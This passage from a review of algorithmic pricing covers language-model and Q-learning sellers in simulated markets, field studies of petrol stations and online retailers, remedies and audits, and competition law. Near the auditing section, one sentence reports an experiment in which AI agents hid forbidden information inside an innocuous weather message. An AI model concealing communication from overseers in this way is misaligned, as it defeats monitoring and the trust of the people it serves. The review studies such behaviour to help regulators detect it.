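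In the trading market described earlier, changing the amount of noise serves the same purpose as changing the currency. When the noise doubles, competing traders and cartels both double their orders. But pairs of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, hardly changed theirs. With noise of 0.5, each trader ordered 0.80 units per unit of value, which looks like fierce competition because it is more than twice the competitive 0.35. With noise of 2, each ordered 0.93, which looks like collusion because it is less than the 1.06 of a cartel.

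Most prompted sellers also followed such rules. Tran and Yu used their own prompt to test six open models, and they tested one of the models both with and without reasoning. The price index changed with the currency in six of the seven cases.

Tran and Yu classified only one of nine prompted pricing agents as punishing. That agent was GPT-5.2, prompted as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but not when told to consider only the current period. Punishing did not guarantee high prices, since only two of the agent's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

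### What the agents write about their prices

Unlike Q-learners, language models can explain their decisions, but their explanations are often a poor guide to what they do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its answers and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16% of answers but did not retaliate. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders exchange messages, the traders proposed acting together in 79–84% of them. They never threatened each other in these messages, and neither responded when the other deviated.

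Agents can also misjudge their own situation. In four of Lee's runs with only Gemini sellers, the sellers all stayed at their opening price of 3.00. They called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave, but each earned 0.034, less than half the competitive profit, and any one of them would have earned 0.487 by dropping to 2.00 alone. DeepSeek sellers described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs that ended near the competitive price. GPT sellers almost never wrote about collusion or cooperation, although their customers often paid more than the monopoly price.

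These texts can suggest what to test. Implanting a plan, as Fish and colleagues did, is more informative than reading one because it can show whether the text affects the price, but it does not show how a rival would respond to a price cut.

### Training a seller by reinforcement learning

Tran and Yu also trained small language models in the two-seller pricing game, mainly Qwen3-0.6B. Before training, it charged several times the monopoly price and ignored its rival. They used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

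- The model plays eight sessions of 16 periods under the same conditions. Its answers differ because it partly chooses at random.
- Each answer gets credit for the profit in that period and, at a discount factor of 0.9, for the profits that follow.
- Answers with more credit than the average of the eight become more likely, and the others less likely.

What the model learned depended on its training partner. Afterwards, Tran and Yu paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

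| Training partner | Usual price against a copy | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A rival that often cheats | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | 1.00 in those seven | No in four, yes in three |

The model trained through self-play learned to add 0.50 to its cost of 1, which is close to the competitive markup of 0.473. When Tran and Yu rescaled the currency by a factor of ten, it still added about 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73, and its profits collapsed. At the original scale, a 10% cut from 1.50 lowers profit even if the rival does not retaliate, because the price is already close to competitive. Copies of the model never systematically undercut each other during training, so the model was not rewarded for tracking its rival's prices.

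Qwen3-0.6B traders developed a similar habit in self-play, where they learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's value. With noise of 2, this earned as much as a cartel would, but when one trader deviated, the other did not respond. The model ordered the same amount when it traded alone, which shows that its restraint did not depend on the other trader.

The model learned to charge about the monopoly price against a tit-for-tat rival, because a price cut won customers for only one period. A version rewarded only for current profit kept undercutting until it reached the competitive price. But tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the model never learned how to respond to a cut. Two copies of the model therefore charge 2.00 and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, although neither would punish the other for undercutting. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to charge a few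 cents less than its rival, and two copies of it drove prices below the competitive level.

The cheater was a rival that normally charged the monopoly price of 1.925, but from the third period on cut its price by 10–25% about half the time. The model learned to copy each cut one period later. Copying raises the model's profit even if it deters nobody. If the rival drops to 1.73 and then returns to 1.925, a model that charges 1.73 in the period of the return earns 0.41, instead of the 0.34 it would earn at 1.925. The model had learned to take advantage of a cheater, but the same rule makes two copies of the model punish each other's price cuts. Unlike opponent shaping, this training did not reward the model for influencing what its rival learned.

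Copying a rival's price cut is a weak punishment. At 2.00, each seller earns 0.333. A seller that cuts to 1.80 for one period earns 0.421, a gain of 0.088. If it returns to 2.00 just as its rival copies the cut, it earns 0.237, a loss of 0.097. If both sellers keep copying each other's previous price, they take turns charging the lower price, and the original cut is unprofitable only for a discount factor above 0.91. Small cuts are profitable even when the rival matches them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price. At 1.96, for example, both sellers would earn slightly more than at 2.00.

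In four of nine runs, a 10% price cut lost money, though only narrowly in two of them. The cut was profitable in three other runs, and in the last two the copies undercut each other into a price war. With so few runs, the true share that leads to enforcement of high prices could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Three of nine runs with other models produced pairs that enforced high prices. Training with PPO instead of GRPO led to enforcement in all three runs, though only narrowly in one.

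Copies trained against tit-for-tat usually charge the same price and earn the same profits as copies trained against the cheater, but only those trained against the cheater respond to a price cut.

### The price war the models never tried

The model could have earned more against the cheating rival. If it answered a price cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the rival's new price and the competitive price, the rival stopped cheating for ten periods. This response was expensive at first, but over a whole episode, a model that always used it would have earned about 5% more than one that copied the cuts.

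None of the nine runs learned to do this, because the model hardly ever tried an early price war. It did so only 5 to 23 times per run, in about 40,000 answers to a price cut. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model gives. If all eight sessions contain the same answer and earn the same profit, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing. The delay before the benefit does not seem to be the reason, since Tran and Yu calculated that an early price war would have received much more credit than copying.

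Copying is also easier because the prompt already shows the number to copy. To test how much this matters, Tran and Yu added a "reference price" of 1.34 to the prompt, low enough to count as a price war. Sixteen of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B then copied the number without using it to punish anyone. They opened at exactly 1.34 in at least 97% of sessions, and most stayed there.

Q-learners, which try every price, did discover the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about thirty times as much experience as the language model. With roughly the same amount of experience, they discovered it in only one of 50 runs.

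Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen the price war. In all four runs, the model started price wars on its own, in 30–58% of its responses. The rival cheated 2.4 times per episode instead of 6.8, and the model's profits rose. The model did not learn to do this when Tran and Yu left the forced price wars out of the updates, or when they forced the same low price in periods that did not follow a cut.

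The learned punishment did not transfer well. Copies of the model again settled at 2.00, a price the cheater never charged. In two runs, the copies punished strongly only after a cut from the monopoly price, which is where the model had learned to punish. In another, they punished strongly only early in a session, apparently because the prompt showed the period number and training sessions had lasted just 16 periods. In all three runs, a 10% cut from 2.00 was profitable. Only the copies from one other run responded to a cut from 2.00 with a price war, and against them every cut that Tran and Yu tested lost money.

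Learning to punish can also cause high prices to collapse. In a run with only three forced price wars per hundred answers, the copies undercut each other by larger and larger amounts until they were in a price war. Prices fell to zero in 38 of 40 sessions.

### From small models to stronger ones

Tran and Yu trained models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters for about 100,000 periods of play. Size alone may not change what models learn from such training. Without this training, four larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, started a price war only twice in 31,543 responses to the cheater's price cut. But the largest matched the cut in 15.6% of its responses, compared with 0.1% for the smallest. Larger models might therefore learn to copy price cuts sooner, and copying is enough to enforce high prices in some pairs.

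A model's reasoning could matter more than its size. A model that works out why a price war would deter its rival could start one deliberately rather than discover the strategy by chance. GPT-5.2, using high reasoning effort, responded to price cuts without any training in the market. But gpt-oss-20b, also using high reasoning effort, did not punish them, and Tran and Yu could not tell whether GPT-5.2's behaviour came from the model or from the notes it kept.

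Reasoning can also lead traders to limit their orders by mistake. In the trading market with two traders and noise of 1, if a trader wrongly expects its rival to order as if the rival were the only trader, its best order given that expectation is 0.53, exactly the cartel amount. With three traders, the same assumption leads it to order nothing. GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning ordered slightly less than the cartel amount but did not respond when its rival deviated. Tran and Yu classified it as following a rule about its rival. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, ordered about the competitive amount.

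Stronger models therefore do not all change their behavior in the same direction, and neither study tested the most capable models from several companies in the pricing game. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a different kind of market, in which Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees. When the researchers repeated the trading with different models and instructions, changing the model affected how well agents negotiated more than changing the instructions did. Results for one model are thus a poor basis for predicting how its successor will set prices.

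## Evidence from real markets

Researchers studying a real market usually see only prices, whereas in a simulation they know every seller's costs, customers and algorithm. A field study can show that prices rose after firms began to use pricing software, but it is much harder to show that the software learned to raise them.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field study covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps and websites for drivers. Stations can also see their rivals' prices this way, as sellers can in the pricing game.

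Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in a summary with the same title. It tracks four aspects of a station's behaviour:

- how many times a day it changes its price
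- how quickly it responds when a competitor changes its price
- how strongly its price responds to the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price responds to local weather.

For each of these, a statistical test finds the week that best divides the station's record into a before and an after. Because a single break could have many causes, a station counts as an adopter only if at least two of its four breaks fall within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

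Stations choose whether to adopt, which complicates the comparison. If struggling stations are the most likely to buy the software, for example, their low margins will hide some of its effect. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on differences between brands, because a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology. Suppose 60% of one brand's stations adopt and 10% of another's, and average margins rise by 0.5 cents per litre more at the first brand than at the second. If the brands don't differ in any other relevant way, the extra adopters, 50% of the first brand's stations, account for the 0.5 cents, so adoption raises a station's margin by 1 cent per litre.

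This reasoning fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time. A new pricing policy for the whole brand could even produce the breaks used to identify adopters. In a draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) partly answered this objection by using the quality of local broadband instead, since the software needs a fast connection. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

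The margin is the retail price minus the wholesale price. The published paper and the summary by Clark and Ershov give these results:

| Stations | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Adopters on average | About +15% |
| Adopters without local competitors | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost +40% |

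Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have raised margins at local monopolies, so it probably weakened competition.

The size of the effect is less certain. The 2021 draft used three aspects of pricing behaviour instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. It estimated an average increase of 9%, and an increase of 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, in two-station markets where both stations adopted. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites 28% for such markets, a figure from an earlier working paper.

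### A year's delay

According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. Stations in these markets became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but not more likely to respond to a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

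The delay fits learning better than it fits a fixed rule, which should affect prices as soon as a station installs it. But the stations' software cannot have learned the way the Q-learners in the 2020 experiment did, because at one price change every five minutes they would have needed about eight years. The software may have needed less time at the stations, since its developers say it trains on past data first. The Q-learners also started price wars after price increases almost as often as after cuts, and nothing similar appears in the German results.

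Managers could also have caused the delay by gradually adjusting the software's settings. Developers say that most customers let the software run without human intervention, but this claim comes from the companies that sell it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants repeatedly overrode their algorithms and undercut algorithmic prices, which discouraged others from adopting algorithms. When participants could choose whether to adopt them, there was only limited evidence that algorithms promote collusion.

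The faster response to price cuts is weaker evidence than it seems, because stations were classified as adopters partly by a change in response speed, and a group selected that way may well respond faster than before. That selection does not explain why stations became quicker to follow cuts but not increases, or why margins rose only when all stations adopted. But a simple instruction to match a rival's price cuts would also produce the difference between cuts and increases, without any learning.

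### Software that pushes prices back up

Online sellers often use repricing tools that follow rules such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival". Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that these tools at first made competition stronger. Sellers that started using them lowered their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

The companies that supply the tools responded by developing "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers take turns changing their prices, one change every five minutes, and each undercuts the other by one cent until the price reaches a floor of $11. One seller then adds a rule that raises its price to $20 every midnight. Five minutes later, its rival's unchanged rule sets a price of $19.99. The undercutting starts again, but there is time for only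 288 one-cent cuts in 24 hours, so the price is still about $17.12 at the next reset. The average price is now about $18.56 instead of $11.

Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. The resulting price cycles resemble those in Klein's experiment, but the sellers' rules produce them without learning. At least one side intended the increase, because the designers of the resetting rule wanted rivals to raise their prices, though a rival whose rule follows the increase may not have intended it.

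Such cycles were rare, even among products with at least one seller known to use a repricing tool. Musolff's model suggests that they could spread, and that the average price over a cycle would then equal the monopoly price. This is a prediction, whereas the 11.4% comes from observed prices.

Fixed pricing rules can also raise prices when nobody wants them to. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) mentions a book on Amazon that one seller priced at 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually reached nearly $24 million.

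### Fast and slow retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers (Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens) from April 2018 to October 2019. They gathered about 3.6 million prices and labelled the retailers A to E without revealing which was which.

| Retailer | When it can change prices | Average price for identical products, compared with A |
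|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | – |
| B | Within an hour | +6.6% |
| C | Once a day | +9.6% |
| D | Once a week | +28% |
| E | Once a week | +33% |

The fast retailers followed the slow ones. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have done so but did not. Over the three days after a change by D, A made 13% more price changes to the same product than usual, and B made 34% more. This comparison makes it less likely that the fast and slow retailers were simply reacting to the same change in costs or demand.

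It is less clear that slow repricing explains the higher prices at D and E. With only five retailers, differences in customers or costs could account for much of the gap. To estimate the effect of pricing technology, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to their data and calculated what would happen if all five set their prices simultaneously. They concluded that the existing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%, effects that do not require collusion.

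### How a matching rule raises prices

The pricing game from the beginning shows why speed matters. Suppose one seller sets its price once a week and the other uses a program that copies this price an hour later. The slow seller's manager knows about the program.

If the slow seller charges the monopoly price of 1.925, both sellers earn 0.337. If the slow seller cuts its price to 1.473, it earns 0.368 for one hour and 0.223 for the other 167 hours of the week, an average of 0.224. Undercutting lowers its average profit, so the slow seller charges the monopoly price and the program copies it. The program uses only the rival's current price and does not learn, and the slow seller does not need an algorithm.

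The fast seller could earn even more in any week by charging 1.66 once its rival has committed to 1.925. Suppose its program replaces the matching rule with one that always charges the most profitable price against the rival's current price. The slow seller now expects the program to undercut it, but knows that raising its own price will make the program charge more too. The slow seller's best price is about 1.638, and the program then charges 1.545.

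| Fast seller's rule | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both set prices at the same time) | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Most profitable reply | 1.638 | 1.545 | 0.237 | 0.295 |
| Exact match | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

Both rules raise the two sellers' prices above the competitive level. With the second rule, the fast seller is also the cheaper one and earns more, which matches the pattern among the five retailers. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown write that the slow sellers in this situation are outmanoeuvred, not colluding, and that they give up on price competition because they can't win it.

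The fast seller earns more with exact matching than with the second rule, but only if its rival believes it will keep matching. Software makes this belief more credible because firms typically change their pricing programs less often than the programs change prices. Brown and MacKay regard this short-run commitment as one of the main ways algorithms alter competition. A manager might install a matching rule just to avoid being undercut, without foreseeing its effect on the rival.

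A difference in speed does not explain the German results, because it should have raised margins even when only one station was fast. Brown and MacKay suggest that the German stations may have colluded, or both may have committed to pricing rules that respond to each other. Rules that match only price cuts would discourage undercutting but would not alone explain why margins rose.

### Shared vendors and shared data

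Competing firms may also buy their software from the same company. According to Harrington (2024), many German petrol stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If both stations in a town used it, the vendor's program could have accounted for how each station's price affected the other, or used data from both. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only when both stations adopted, and a shared vendor could explain this even if neither station's software had learned to punish the other. Their data do not show which vendor each station used.

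Well-known legal cases have the same ambiguity. Sivachandran and Paleja present the US government's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, as an example of algorithms that learned to act like a cartel. But Clark and Ershov write that earlier lawsuits against the company alleged that landlords coordinated through its algorithm. The law treats such coordination differently from independent learning, and it is weak evidence of what separate algorithms would do. In another case, British poster sellers used simple pricing algorithms to carry out an explicit cartel agreement.

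Access to data also affects prices, and restricting it can unexpectedly weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studied petrol retailers that shared detailed, frequent price data until an antitrust settlement ended one retailer's access. Competition then weakened. A firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot respond to them quickly, much like the slow seller above. Its rivals know that it will hold its price, so they have less reason to fear a price war.

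### Telling the causes apart

Researchers often have to infer whether a seller uses an algorithm at all. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), a field study, does so from how closely a seller's prices move with its competitors' prices, but prices can also move together because costs do. The study finds that the relationship between algorithm use and prices is more favourable to customers where searching is harder for them. This fits its model, in which algorithms collude on advertising as well as prices, and suggests that algorithmic collusion need not make products more expensive.

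Researchers cannot tell from prices alone whether a program learns. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning, the algorithm used in most simulations, is widespread in real pricing. Some vendors advertise machine learning but disclose little about their methods. To identify the cause of a price increase, researchers would need the software's records, the dates each firm installed or changed it, and information about the vendor and its data sources.

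| Possible cause | What the records would show | Change that should lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | The program changed its own response to price cuts after observing profits | Erasing what it has learned, at least until it learns again |
| Learning errors | The program has poor estimates for prices it rarely tries | More experimentation, or better estimates for untried prices |
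| Fixed matching or resetting | The rule stays the same until a person edits it | Removing the rule or slowing its response |
| Shared vendor or data | One program uses several competitors' data or sets prices for them jointly | Separating the competitors' data and pricing decisions |

Some of this evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software at petrol stations. If researchers knew each station's vendor, they could compare towns where all stations use the same software with towns where they use different products. If margins rose only in the first group, a shared vendor would be the more likely explanation. If they rose equally in both, independent learning or fixed rules would become more plausible.

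Researchers would need an experiment to distinguish learning from fixed rules. A firm could raise or lower its price at random times while researchers recorded how its rivals' programs responded and whether those programs had changed since installation. They would also need sales figures to find out whether a price cut was profitable. The German database contains prices and station characteristics, so researchers can use it to see that a rival followed a cut, but not how many customers the first station gained before the rival responded.

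## Preventing and detecting harmful outcomes

A remedy works only if it addresses the cause of the harm. Removing the threat of a price war does not help if two sellers have never tried a lower price, and banning data sharing does not affect programs that use only public prices. Options include changing the learning program or the market it sells in, or leaving both alone and checking the results afterwards.

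### Changing the learner

Counterfactual updating and better feedback can lower high prices if estimation errors cause them. Sivachandran and Paleja instead target retaliation with CURB ("Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection").

The first part of CURB penalizes an agent for reacting to a rival's price cuts. CURB classifies the rival's prices over the last 500 periods as low if they were below the rival's median price and high otherwise. It then compares how the agent priced after low and high prices using the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all prices, of the absolute difference between the probabilities of charging that price in the two cases. If an agent charges 1.925 in 90% of periods after a high price and in 20% after a low one, and otherwise charges 1.473, the distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. CURB subtracts λ times this distance from the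 agent's profit, measured in units of the monopoly profit. With λ = 0.2, the agent in the example loses 14% of the monopoly profit per period.

Two agents that no longer react to each other could still stay at the monopoly price. CURB therefore also gives each agent five invented experiences every 100 periods. In each, the agent undercuts a rival that keeps its price high and does not retaliate.

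In the two-seller pricing game, the profit index was 0.88 without CURB. A penalty strength of 0.05 made little difference and 0.1 reduced the index somewhat, while 0.2 and 0.5 brought it close to zero, with prices of about 1.47. CURB needed both the penalty and the invented experiences, since the penalty alone only partly lowered the index and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. With three sellers, the index came close to zero only at a penalty strength of 0.5. CURB also worked when firms chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced the index among deep Q-networks. Each result comes from 20 runs.

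Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that no equilibrium based on punishment survives a strong enough penalty. If CURB classifies the rival's prices perfectly, the condition is

λ > R² / [(1 − δ) × L],

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible profit in one period, and L is the discounted profit that a seller loses through punishment. In the pricing game, R is about 1. If the rival punishes by charging the competitive price forever, L is 6.8 and λ must exceed about 2.9. If it does so for only one period, λ must exceed about 58. The experiments never went above 0.5, so the theorem does not explain their results.

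The proof also seems to have a gap. A Q-learner with a settled strategy incurs the same penalty whichever price it charges next, so the penalty does not change which price has the highest value in its Q-table. A pair of learners that punishes price cuts could therefore keep the same strategies. The case for CURB rests on the experiments, in which costs and demand never changed and every seller used the method.

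Real sellers would face further problems. To invent an experience, the program needs the profit that an undercut would have earned, and a firm with that figure could use counterfactual updating directly. CURB might also penalise ordinary competition, because sellers with similar costs tend to change their prices in the same direction. Firms would have to be forced to use it, since lowering the index from 0.88 to zero cuts each seller's profit by about 31%.

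The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suggests in *AI and collusion* (2026) that firms using language models stress-test the wording of their prompts and add explicit instructions not to collude. Testing the wording makes sense because small changes to the prompt affected prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. An instruction not to collude may be less effective with a model that keeps prices high by following a rule of thumb, since the model would not classify this as collusion.

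### Steering buyers towards cheaper sellers

An online marketplace decides which products its customers see, so it can reward sellers for cutting prices. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied two ways to do this.

The simpler rule, which shows buyers only the cheapest products, helps most when sellers do not collude. Suppose buyers in the two-seller pricing game see only one product. Competing sellers then cut their prices to their cost of 1, and consumer surplus rises from 0.715 to 1.005 despite the reduced choice. Perfectly colluding sellers charge 1.80 instead of 1.925, but consumer surplus falls from 0.327 to 0.291 because the lower price does not make up for the missing product.

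Johnson and colleagues then tested the rule on Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95. They also varied the parameter for how different the products seem to buyers, which is 0.25 in the original game.

| | Parameter 0.25 | Parameter 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.473 | 1.100 |
| Monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.893 |
| Q-learners' price without steering | 1.682 | 1.737 |
| Change in price if all buyers see one product | −7% | −8% |
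| Change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |

When the products were very similar, buyers lost little by seeing only one of them. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, steering 70% of buyers raised consumer surplus in 83% of cases with similar products, but in only 13% of cases with more distinct ones.

The second rule also takes past prices into account. The seller that buyers see today stays on display tomorrow unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This makes it harder to punish a price cut. Suppose two colluding sellers charge 1.80 and the platform shows one at random each period, so each earns 0.276 on average. One of them undercuts slightly, wins all the buyers and earns about 0.55 that period. If the margin is 1.30, this seller can then charge 1.30 forever, because a rival would need a negative price to displace it. It earns 0.283 per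 period, more than the 0.276 it earned by colluding. Each seller therefore gains by being the first to undercut, however much it values future profit.

Q-learners responded strongly to this rule, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. In the version published in 2023, Johnson and colleagues explain that the rule stops the algorithms from taking turns serving buyers and splitting the profits. But the rule favours one seller over another, and a large margin could also protect that seller from a new rival with lower costs.

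Steering can raise a platform's profits, depending on how it charges sellers, but the platform may not want lower prices. In simulations of recommender systems, *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that a revenue-maximising platform leads sellers to keep prices relatively high, even when the sellers aimed only to sell as much as possible and would have charged the lowest price.

### Separating sellers that have learned together

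Q-learners usually fail to keep prices high when they face an unfamiliar rival, so an authority could try to break up established pairs, for example by making firms reset or replace their programs. But new pairs that keep learning regain most of the lost profit, so the authority would have to repeat the intervention. It also could not match sellers with new rivals in a town with only two petrol stations.

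Steering may have more lasting effects. Sivachandran and Paleja trained Q-learners under each of Johnson and colleagues' two rules and then tested them in the ordinary market. The profit index was 0.07 for agents trained under the simple rule and 0.04 for those trained under the other. The test shows what the agents had learned, but not whether they would return to high prices if they kept learning without the rule.

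A more varied market might also help. The CMA cites a 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues, who found that having more AI agents, and more diverse ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. Mixing algorithms lowered prices in some of the experiments described earlier, but Lee's results for mixed groups of language models were inconclusive.

### Auditing a seller's prices

A high price alone is weak evidence of cooperation. Costs may have risen, a full transmission line may have left a power plant without competitors, or a language model may have set a price so high that it reduced its own profit. Auditors therefore need to compare the price with what would have been profitable at the time.

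In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a statistical test that an authority could apply to the data a seller's algorithm collects. The test is based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A competitive algorithm adapts to market conditions, so its regret should shrink over time. The test allows for sellers that have useful private information about demand or costs.

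In the pricing game, two sellers that both charge 1.473 have no regret. If both charge 1.925, each could have earned 0.412 instead of 0.337 by charging 1.66, so each seller's regret is about 0.074 per period. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so the regret is the same even if the rival would have answered the cut with a price war. The test can therefore detect high prices without the authority needing to know whether they result from punishment, matching rules or insufficient exploration.

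The test measures calibrated regret by checking, for each price the seller charged, whether another price would have earned more in those periods. Comparing the seller's profit only with that of the best fixed price is not enough. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that a rival can manipulate a seller that meets this standard into charging high prices. The authority should also audit every seller in the market, because in the example by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the seller that is led to high prices could pass while its rival, which plans around it, would fail.

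The main difficulty is estimating profits at prices the seller rarely charged. The original test required the algorithm to have some chance of choosing every available price. The refined version drops this requirement and calculates the highest regret compatible with the data. A seller that hardly experiments may then fail the test because it cannot show that other prices would have been less profitable.

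The audit needs far less data to detect prices well above the competitive level than prices slightly above it. Suppose each customer buys either one unit or nothing, and demand is stable. If both sellers charge 1.925, about 75 customers need to see a test price of 1.66 before the gain is twice its standard error. If both charge 1.55, the best alternative price would earn only 0.0019 more per customer, and the same precision takes roughly 70,000 customers.

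Sellers can also cheat by overstating their costs, as the refined version acknowledges. A seller with a cost of 1 that charges 1.925 when its rival charges the same price would appear to be maximising its profit if it claimed a cost of 1.53. An authority would need invoices or other evidence of costs as well as the algorithm's data.

If investigators have access to the programs, they can also force a price cut in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did. Reading what language-model agents write to each other is less reliable. The CMA describes an experiment in which agents that were told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

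### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, for example by telling each other their pricing plans. Under both laws, a firm may watch its rivals' public prices and decide independently how to respond.

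Harrington concluded that firms do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act when their separately installed Q-learners learn to collude, because the managers never communicated or agreed on anything. The law focuses on communication between human managers partly because nobody can inspect the strategy in a manager's head. A program's strategy can be examined and tested, so Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing programs that have certain collusive properties.

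When competitors use the same pricing software, information can pass between them through the supplier. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. According to the CMA, such indirect exchanges can be illegal in the UK even without an explicit agreement to coordinate prices. A firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect that a price recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. The supplier can be liable too.

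In a UK market investigation, the CMA may also be able to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. This power could cover independent learners, although the CMA does not say it has used the power against them.

### Enforcement and new laws in 2025 and 2026

The best-known American case concerns shared data. In November 2025, the US Justice Department and the rent software company RealPage agreed to settle their lawsuit. The settlement imposes a three-year monitorship and limits the collection and use of non-public data (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025).

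The settlement sets separate rules for running RealPage's software and for training it. RealPage may not use competitors' sensitive non-public information when it calculates a rent, and it may not train its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The Justice Department says the company must also stop surveying the market for non-public data to use in its recommendations, and may not facilitate discussions among landlords about pricing strategies. A court approved the deal in May 2026, though MLex calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. By July, the court had also entered a final consent judgment for LivCor, one of the landlords.

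These terms deal with information sharing, so they would not stop two landlords' separate programs from using public listings to learn to keep rents high. The law firm Taft goes further, arguing in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords can continue mostly as before.

New state laws also concentrate on shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing these algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing others into adopting their recommendations. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices using data from several owners. Neither law is aimed at firms whose programs learn separately.

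The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors make a firm responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. The firm is therefore liable if the algorithm engages in an illegal practice, but the guidelines do not make independent learning illegal. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has indicated that several investigations into algorithmic pricing are under way.

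TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* describes a case that the CMA opened in March 2026 against Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar. The CMA suspects the three hotel chains of sharing sensitive information through CoStar's pricing tool. It now offers leniency to firms that report information exchanges through a shared algorithm, and rewards of up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels. It can fine firms that break competition law up to 10% of their annual turnover.

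UK regulators take a similar approach to AI agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of the CMA and three other regulators, published a paper on these agents in March 2026. It lists algorithmic collusion among the risks, but all four regulators agree that most agents fall within existing rules, according to Reed Smith. In the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, a senior CMA official says that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do. The forum's joint statement of October 2026, which the CMA summarises in *Agentic AI and consumers*, also sets out how existing frameworks apply.

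### Does the law need to change?

Supporters of new rules can point out that high prices harm buyers whether or not firms agreed on them, and that punishing only agreements gives firms a reason to delegate pricing to a program and avoid finding out how it works. Holding firms responsible for their programs' actions does not solve this problem, because a firm is liable only if those actions are illegal.

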